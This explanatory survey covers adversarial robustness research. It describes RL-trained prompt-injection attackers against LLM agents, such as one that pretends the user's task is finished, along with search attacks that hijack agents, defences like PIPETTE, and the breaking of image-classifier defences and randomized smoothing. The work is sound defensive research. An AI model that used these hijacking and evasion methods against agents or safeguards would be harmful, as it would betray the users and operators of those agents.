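Training on prompt injections did not clearly make GPT-5.6 more resistant to jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI described this evaluation as unfinished, so a modest gain is still possible. But the result resembles the findings for images, where training on one kind of change often gave little protection against another.

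OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with new methods aimed at robustness. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because attacking models wrote many of OpenAI's test jailbreaks specifically to beat earlier GPT models.

These tests are better designed than the one behind the 0.05% figure. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, and all the attacks in its multi-turn test, came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. GPT-6 Astra improved on both. In the multi-turn test, the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt in a series, which makes the score closer to robust accuracy for images than an average success rate is. But the attackers still came from inside the company. OpenAI also changed much else about the model at the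 same time, so we can't tell from the results how much adversarial training contributed.

### When a better attacker makes a worse teacher

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether an attacker with a higher success rate supplies better training data. They used two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models that learn to write injections by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each success.

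The experiment had three stages:

1. Each attacker trained against an undefended agent on 560 simulated tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the agent on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate recorded good behaviour.
3. They tested the defended agents on 40 tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attacks that the agents had not trained on.

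PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. Yet after reinforcement learning, the strongest of the three test attacks hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's collection in 47.5% of tasks and the agent trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

The table also includes PIPETTE-Red, a third attacker that He and colleagues built in response. The last two columns give the success rate of the strongest test attack, so lower numbers mean a better defence.

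| Agent | Attacker | Training tasks broken | Injections collected | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
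| Llama-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection led to a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but the evidence is weak. The largest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is a difference between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. If the two agents were equally easy to hijack, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The other three gaps are one task, two tasks, and one task in the opposite direction. The experiment shows that doubling an attacker's success rate doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't establish that stronger attackers usually produce worse defences.

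The rates also overstate how often such agents would fail in general. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) explains that He et al. chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B.

### Thousands of copies of a few tricks

He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept reusing the same strategies. Once an attacker finds a strategy that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can earn high rewards by using it on every task. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one strategy learns to resist that strategy and little else.

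Both attackers have features meant to prevent repetition, but these act on the wording of attacks rather than the strategy. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker could satisfy a reward for variety by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text while using the same strategy.

To test the idea, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They then reduced thousands of descriptions to a short dictionary of basic strategies. Another language model rated how well the dictionary explained a new attack, and they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the attack uses known strategies, even if its wording is new.

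They applied this measure to attacks that none of the three attackers had produced. If an attacker kept discovering new strategies, its growing dictionary should explain these unseen attacks increasingly well. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the first two of nine measurements, which is consistent with the repetition account.

PIPETTE-Red adds a coverage reward to the usual reward for success:

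coverage reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack).

A working injection gets a bonus of 0.1 if the dictionary explains it at 0.9, and 0.8 if the dictionary explains it at 0.2. A failed injection gets no bonus, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange text that doesn't work. He and colleagues rebuild the dictionary regularly during training, so a new strategy soon brings little bonus and the attacker has to look for another.

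With this reward, the score on unseen attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B, and training on the resulting collections gave the best defence in all four settings. This supports the idea that variety matters, but PIPETTE-Red also broke more tasks and collected more injections than competing methods, which may explain part of the improvement. The measure of variety is also uncertain because nobody has checked the language model's judgements against human ones.

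### Results against attackers who keep trying

The full PIPETTE method also changes how the agent trains. It reduced the average success rate of prewritten attacks that the agents had not trained on. On AgentDojo, this rate fell from 33.29% to 0.48% for Qwen3-4B and from 13.48% to 0.43% for Llama-8B.

He and colleagues then used two attacks that repeatedly rewrite an injection based on the agent's responses, making up to about 250 attempts per task. TAP explores a tree of rewrites and drops unpromising branches, while GENETIC evolves a population of injections over many generations. The comparison includes two other trained defences. Meta-SecAlign is a later version of SecAlign, and SecOPD trains the agent to match what a copy of it does when the injection is removed. The last column gives the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

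| Agent | Defence | TAP succeeds | GENETIC succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.90% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | developer's own training | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.52% |
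| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.48% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to give developers' and users' instructions priority over text from tools, yet GENETIC hijacked it in 37 of the 40 tasks. After PIPETTE, GENETIC succeeded in four.

Testing only with prewritten attacks would have hidden much of the difference between the defences. On Qwen3.6-27B, prewritten attacks on AgentDojo had an average success rate of 0.52% against SecOPD and 0.48% against PIPETTE, but GENETIC succeeded six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE.

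Even so, this is a fairly easy test of PIPETTE. The search attacks used a small language model to write the injections, and He and colleagues gave it no instructions for getting around PIPETTE, so these were not adaptive attacks in the full sense used for image classifiers. They also trained each agent for only one round, so they did not look for new weaknesses that the training might have created. The training and test benchmarks share some general-purpose tools, such as email and calendars, so the test tasks were not entirely unfamiliar. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used strong adaptive attacks to get past most of the published defences they tested against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including many whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

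### The cost in usefulness

A model that refuses too much can look robust. An agent that abandons its task whenever it reads something resembling an instruction will rarely follow injected instructions, but it will also fail at many ordinary tasks, because real emails and documents often contain instructions.

In He and colleagues' experiments, plain adversarial training also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Training Llama-8B to imitate good behaviour on RL-Hammer's collection lowered the share of these tasks it completed from 40.21% to 15.46%, while reinforcement learning on the same collection lowered it to 29.90%. Imitation gave lower hijacking rates than reinforcement learning in every setting, but part of its apparent robustness may come from agents doing less.

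One likely reason for the loss is that the agent gets only one reward for a long series of actions. An agent that ignores an injection but stops too early gets 0, the same as one that obeys it, so the reward doesn't show which action was the mistake. PIPETTE adds a reward for each token the agent writes. The developer knows where the injection is during training, so the method can compare how likely the agent would be to write each token if told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if told to follow it. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 gets about +1.8, one with the reverse gets about −1.8, and one that is equally likely either way gets 0. He and colleagues also train the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request before taking it.

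They measured what each part contributed on Qwen3-4B, using an attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation:

| Training | Attack succeeds | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reinforcement learning on attacks | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the check before acting | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the check and the reward for each token | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

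Nearly all the protection came from reinforcement learning on PIPETTE-Red's attacks. The additions mainly helped the agent finish the user's work despite the attack. The final agent completed three more of the 97 ordinary tasks than the undefended agent, a difference too small to count as an improvement, but there is no sign of a loss. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the agent completed the user's task less often under GENETIC after PIPETTE training, 90% of the time compared with 97.5% before.

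OpenAI reports that training its much larger models on GPT-Red's attacks caused no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals on tests designed to reveal them. The announcement included no figures for this claim. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra refused harmless requests less often than GPT-5.6 while handling harmful ones more safely. If these results hold, robustness training reduces ordinary performance less in language models than in image classifiers, which lose about 8 to 14 points of clean accuracy on average. This may be because ignoring a planted instruction mostly requires keeping track of who is asking for what, which also helps on ordinary tasks.

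## Can an image classifier become robust without seeing attacks?

An image classifier that got its robustness from its design and clean data might avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training, including vulnerability to kinds of attack not used in training. Researchers have proposed many such classifiers, but nearly all of them failed under careful attack. The most promising recent one, a network of coupled oscillators from September 2026, has a higher reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any adversarially trained network on RobustBench, but its developers' own tests show that this figure is too high.

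### The record since 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences in 2018. Seven relied on disrupted gradients, and the other two were forms of adversarial training. Under the team's attacks, six of the seven kept at most 9% accuracy without adversarial training. The seventh kept 55%, on handwritten digits.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was meant to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each colour value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the value usually changes none of the digits, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The inventors designed their own attack on the encoding, and a network trained on clean data kept 50% accuracy against it at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding instead,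 and accuracy fell to 0%.

The inventors also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their main white-box attack. But accuracy was only 67% under attacks transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. A transferred attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking, and in this case the white-box attack was failing to find adversarial examples that existed. The smooth-ramp attack later cut accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

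### Averaging out a defence's randomness

Many defences add randomness, for example by shifting or resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. The gradient then changes with every random draw, so a step that works for one draw may fail for the next. Attackers' standard response is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws before each step. Suppose the true average gradient for a pixel is +1, but single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, while the average of 100 draws has the correct sign 98% of the time.

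One 2018 defence randomly resized photographs and padded their edges, on the theory that an attack covering all the random choices would be computationally impossible. It kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack in the original paper. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% by averaging over the random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

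An attack on a randomised defence often doesn't need to average over several random draws at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated published attacks on five such defences using one draw per step, changing only the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, because a long series of small steps, each with a fresh draw, does much of the same averaging.

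More randomness makes attacks harder but also makes the classifier less accurate, unless it learns to give the same answer for every random draw. A classifier that does this perfectly behaves as if the randomness weren't there, so the attacker can ignore it. Gao and colleagues proved this trade-off for a simple task. They also found that real networks became less robust as they learned to handle the defence's random changes.

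### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that combines randomness with several other ideas. They started with ResNet152, a network already trained on ImageNet, and adapted it to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without using any attacks. The classifier works in three steps:

1. It makes copies of the 32-by-32 image at 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges them to the original size, and stacks all four versions into one input. Each version also gets random noise, a small random shift, and slight random changes in contrast and colour.
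2. It makes a separate prediction from the activity in each of many layers, instead of only from the last one.
3. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer.

The second step relies on an experiment with an ordinary ResNet152. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the network's final answer, changing it from dog to car, for example, and found that predictions from most earlier layers remained correct. Attacks on early or middle layers also did most of their damage near the targeted layer. An attacker would therefore have to fool many layers at once.

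Taking the average of the layers' scores would waste this advantage, because one badly fooled layer could outweigh the rest. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores:

| Layer | Dog | Car | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| D (fooled) | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 6.25 | – | – |
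| Third-highest | – | – | 0 | −2 |

It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing in this example because both maximums are already 0. Finally, it takes the third-highest score for each class. The average gives "car", but CrossMax gives "dog".

Three such networks combined had a robust accuracy of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The CIFAR-100 figure was more than 5 points above that of the best adversarially trained network at the time. The tests used only 128 CIFAR-10 images and 512 CIFAR-100 images, so the CIFAR-10 figure has a sampling error of about 4 points. Attacks on the combined model tended to produce recognisable features of the target class instead of noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model with this property will be robust.

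### How a better attack broke it

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the single-network version with the released code and attacked it at the standard budget of 8/255. Each row in the table from the third PGD attack onwards adds to the one before it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
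| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and draws, and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack. The resulting images also fooled the full model, so CrossMax had mostly been keeping PGD from finding adversarial examples. Combining this attack with a second one lowered accuracy slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%.

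These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, with ten repetitions to account for the model's randomness. A hundred images are too few to distinguish 11% from 14%, but sampling error can't explain a drop from 62% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack the 72% model directly because it wasn't public. It used the same rule to combine three networks of the same kind, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

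Their first version of this evaluation was wrong because each stage of the attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The final changes could be ten times as large as allowed. Fort found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk so that a separate program can test them on the original defence.

The original evaluation also failed a simple check. Zhang and colleagues retrained the model's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found only 60% of them. The recognisable attack images had also been misleading, because robust models often produce such images but a fragile model can too.

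### Networks of coupled oscillators

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a pendulum or a flashing firefly. Oscillators are coupled if each one affects the timing of others, and coupled oscillators often fall into step. The Kuramoto model describes this with one equation. If oscillator i is at angle θᵢ in its cycle, the angle changes at the rate

ωᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is its natural speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength with which oscillator j pulls on it. A positive Jᵢⱼ pulls the two into step, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite points of the cycle.

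Suppose ten oscillators are at 0° and an attack has shifted an eleventh to 30°. If each of the ten pulls on it with strength 0.1, the total pull is 10 × 0.1 × sin 30° = 0.5. After half a unit of time, the eleventh moves back about 0.25 radians, or 14°.

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built image classifiers from such units. Each neuron is an arrow of length 1, which in two dimensions works like a clock hand. The image and the other neurons repeatedly turn the arrows, with coupling strengths learned in training. After a few steps, the network computes weighted sums of the arrows and passes on the lengths of these sums. Two arrows that point the same way add up to length 2, while two opposite arrows cancel out, so the network responds to how the arrows point relative to one another.

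Neighbours may correct a neuron that an attack has disturbed, but the design does not guarantee it. An ℓ∞ attack can alter every pixel and so disturb the neighbours too, and some of the learned couplings may push arrows apart.

Miyato and colleagues trained their networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary image alterations but no attacks. They tested them with AutoAttack, averaging over the random starting positions of the arrows:

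| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated convolution layers, no oscillators | 93.46% | 0.00% |
| Convolutional oscillators, 2 dimensions | 88.91% | 58.91% |
| Oscillators with attention, 2 dimensions | 91.23% | 51.56% |
| Oscillators with attention, 4 dimensions | 93.51% | 0.00% |

The robust networks have lower clean accuracy, but a general insensitivity to detail doesn't seem to explain their robustness. An ordinary ResNet trained on noisy images had 83.9% clean accuracy and 25.5% robust accuracy, while an oscillator network with similar clean accuracy (84.6%) had 64.9% robust accuracy.

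The robustness also depends on a small part of the update rule. Before turning an arrow, the network removes the part of the push that points along the arrow. When Miyato and colleagues left out this projection, which affects only how far each arrow turns, robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 0.1%.

### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, added a stage of training without labels to these networks and called the result Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). In this stage, the network receives two altered versions of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to predict its internal representation of one from the other. Ordinary training with labels then starts from a slowly changing average of the network's weights.

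On CIFAR-10, OPL reached 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% robust accuracy, averaged over five training runs. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 50.44%. Training ran on a single graphics card and took about 1/358 of the computation used to train the record-holding adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues. OPL's robust accuracy isn't directly comparable with that network's, since RobustBench excludes models with random components.

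Habibi and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive training | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators alone, 2 dimensions | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| OPL, 2 dimensions | 86.81% | 76.63% |
| OPL, 4 dimensions | 92.06% | 0.03% |

Predictive training made no difference to the ResNet's robustness but appeared to add nearly 12 points to the oscillators' robustness. Moving from two dimensions to four removed almost all of it. Running the oscillators for five steps per layer instead of three also reduced clean accuracy to 65.36% and robust accuracy to 54.05%.

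Habibi and colleagues conjecture that arrows in two dimensions are too tightly tied to one another for each to follow the attack, and that four dimensions would give them enough freedom to do so. Gradient masking that occurs only in two dimensions would produce the same table. Miyato and colleagues saw two-dimensional oscillators fluctuate noisily from one step to the next, which could easily make gradients less useful to an attacker.

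An earlier defence based on a dynamical system replaced the first layer of a ResNet with a stabilised differential equation. It kept 62.35% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, well above a comparable network trained with TRADES. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* traces this result to the equation's solver, whose changing step size disrupted the gradients that PGD uses. An attack that used no gradients got past the defence.

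### What the borrowed attack shows

Habibi and colleagues also computed 100-step PGD attacks on a separate ResNet-50 and tested OPL on the resulting images. Accuracy fell to 70.59%, compared with 76.63% in the main test and 76.10% under 100 steps of PGD on OPL itself. Each of these images stays within the budget, so any image that OPL gets wrong is an adversarial example. The main test must therefore have missed such examples for at least about 6% of the test images.

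The same thing happened with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where PGD on OPL left 82.11% accuracy and the borrowed attack left 78.52%. Thermometer encoding showed the same warning sign in 2018. Habibi and colleagues accept that the main figure is not a worst case and that stronger attacks may lower it. They point out that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left a higher accuracy of 81.81%, as expected if the gradients were useful. But this shows only that Square Attack is weaker than PGD here, and the borrowed attack is stronger than PGD.

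Even 70.59% overstates the classifier's robustness, because an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. The main test broke about 10% of the images and the borrowed attack about 16%. Accuracy under both would be just under 71% if they broke mostly the same images, and about 60% if they broke entirely different ones.

The borrowed attack also casts doubt on the benefit of predictive training. Oscillators without that training scored 67.05% under this attack, only 3.5 points below OPL, so much of the 12-point gain in the main test may come from gradients that are harder for an attack to follow. The attack lowered OPL's accuracy by 16 points, while attacks borrowed from a clean-trained network lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model by only 1.3. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed in source network and number of steps, but it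 suggests that OPL still uses many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use.

The results may not be stable either. Two runs listed with identical settings reached 75.85% and 30.13% robust accuracy. Either the list of experiments omits a difference between them or contains an error, or the method sometimes fails for no apparent reason. Another run with the default settings reached 74.20%, more than three standard deviations below the reported average.

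As of early December 2026, no outside team appears to have published an evaluation of OPL. Until one does, the robust accuracy of 76.63% should count as disproved, and 70.59% as an upper limit that a determined attacker would probably lower.

### What human vision shows

Ensemble Everything Everywhere and the oscillator networks both use ideas from biology. People are the best evidence that robust vision is possible without training on computed attacks, since they recognised most of the CIFAR-10 images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. But those attacks targeted a network, and attacks designed with people in mind do affect them somewhat.

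In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed attacks on a group of image networks with an added layer that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of view. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. Flipping the perturbation keeps its size but breaks its match with the picture, so visual noise alone can't explain the extra mistakes.

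Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither version showed a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

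So human vision shares some of the sensitivities of neural networks. The effect is much weaker in people, because a slight preference in a forced choice is a much smaller error than mistaking a vase for a cat. Nobody knows how much a stronger attack could affect people. Both teams had to use attacks made for neural networks, since nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, and attacks transferred this way can make a system look much less vulnerable than it is.

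The experiments also don't identify what protects people. A brief glimpse leaves little time for eye movements or for signals from later brain areas back to earlier ones, and either might normally correct mistakes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesize that the eye's constant small movements help, which is why their model shifts its copies of the image at random, but they did not test this on people. People also learn from years of seeing moving, three-dimensional scenes, so the protection may come more from experience than from the design of the visual system.

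### Tests for a new defence

The failures since 2018 suggest some tests that any defence of this kind should pass before its robust accuracy is taken seriously:

- **Borrowed attacks from several sources.** These should include adversarially trained networks and close relatives of the defended model. For OPL, the four-dimensional version and the one without the projection would be good sources, because gradient attacks work well on both.
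- **Enough averaging.** The tester should increase the number of steps and random draws until accuracy stops falling. Zhang and colleagues kept gaining up to about 100 draws per step, while the main test of OPL used 20 and its PGD tests used 5.
- **A version without randomness.** Habibi and colleagues report 76.81% robust accuracy for an OPL network with fixed starting positions. Such a network can face all four attacks in the standard AutoAttack, whereas the version for randomised models has only two, both based on gradients.
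- **Attacks on a simplified model.** The tester should replace any part that might disrupt the gradients, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax, and try the resulting images on the full model.
- **An unlimited budget.** An attacker who may change the image completely should always succeed. If some accuracy remains, the attack is at fault.
- **Planted adversarial examples.** The attack should find nearly all of them in a model altered to contain one near every image.
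- **A separate check of the attacked images.** A second program should confirm that every change is within the budget.
- **Attacks by outsiders.** The developers should release their code and trained weights so that others can design attacks for the finished model. Habibi and colleagues have released their training and evaluation code, so other researchers can already train OPL networks and run these tests.

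## Can noise and denoising make an ordinary classifier robust?

Attackers defeat most randomized defences by averaging over the randomness. In randomized smoothing, the defender does the averaging, classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common answer. A theorem gives a distance within which no attack can change that answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on which attack is used, but it covers only small changes and takes thousands of runs of the network per image.

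### The certified radius

Take any classifier f and an image x. The smoothed classifier gives x the class that f most often gives to x plus random noise, where the noise in each colour value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most common class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed answer stays the same under every change with an ℓ2 size below

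R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normal variable is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker could reach that radius by changing about 400 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by 8/255 each.

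At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has a total length of about 194, far more than the attacker's change of 0.64. But the noise is spread over all directions, and along the one direction the attacker chooses, its standard deviation is only 0.5. Moving the image by 0.64 therefore shifts the cloud of noisy copies by about 1.3 standard deviations, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The classifier gives any particular noisy picture the same label whichever cloud it came from, so the vote can change only as much as the two clouds differ.

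The proof finds the classifier for which the vote changes fastest. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. If 90% of the copies are on the correct side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, from the boundary. Shifting the image by 0.3 lowers the correct share to 75%, and shifting it by 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Any other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as many votes, so 0.64 is safe for all of them. Because the worst-case classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, although a real network may withstand more.

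### Sampling and confidence

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it as pA, use one minus the bound as pB, and compute the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

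Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the radius in the example shrinks only from 0.64 to about 0.63. If 900 of 1,000 votes agree, it shrinks to about 0.56.

Large radii are harder to certify. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. A larger radius requires either far more samples or more noise, and more noise hides more of the picture. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Classifying an image without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

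### Why the guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every value in an image at once. If the image has d values and each changes by ε, the whole change has ℓ2 size ε√d. The certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore the certified ℓ2 radius divided by √d. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists this conversion among the method's main problems. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about 3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on ImageNet, a tenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Covering that budget would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1.

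Another kind of noise wouldn't help much. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise giving an ℓ∞ guarantee for every possible classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to d in nearly all pixels. The ℓ∞ radius obtained by dividing the Gaussian radius by √d is therefore close to the best possible. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each value.

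This is less of a problem if the extra pixels add little new information. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels turns each pixel into 16, and averaging those 16 cuts the noise to a quarter. The defender can then use four times as much noise, which makes the ℓ2 radius four times as large. Since √d also grows fourfold, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. But the ℓ2 radii researchers certify on ImageNet are still well below 6.1.

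### Putting a denoiser in front

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy images. Ordinary classifiers don't, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a single classifier. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, meaning that it was both correct and certified to that radius on 4% of the test images. Adding the denoiser raised this to 33%, or 31% when they trained the denoiser without access to the classifier's weights.

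Many earlier defences also tried to clean up attacked images, but attackers soon broke them. Those defences had to remove a perturbation that the attacker designed, whereas the denoiser here only has to remove random noise that the defender added, which is a standard problem with good solutions.

Image generators have since provided much better denoisers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier that had 88.6% clean accuracy, without retraining either. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The second row gives the best earlier result at each radius, drawn from several methods.

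| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best result before the diffusion denoiser | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Purpose-built denoiser, ordinary classifier, 2020 | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At a radius of 0.5, the diffusion version is 14 points better than the previous record, and its clean accuracy is 82.8%. It loses its lead at larger radii because the denoiser generates new details when little of the picture is left, and these may belong to another class.

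Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model for a single step because this gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the usual long series of steps gives a sharp one that may show something different from the original. Training the model on many noise levels also helps. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier labeled 60.1% correctly when a denoiser trained only at that noise level cleaned them first, and 72.3% when a standard diffusion model did.

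### Certificates since 2022

The diffusion denoiser makes mistakes, and the classifier was not trained on the resulting pictures. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this by drawing random noise, adjusting it with steps like those of PGD to make the denoised picture as misleading as possible, and training the classifier on the result. They report new records for ℓ2 certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method is a form of adversarial training that attacks the noise instead of the image, so it does not provide robustness without training on attacks.

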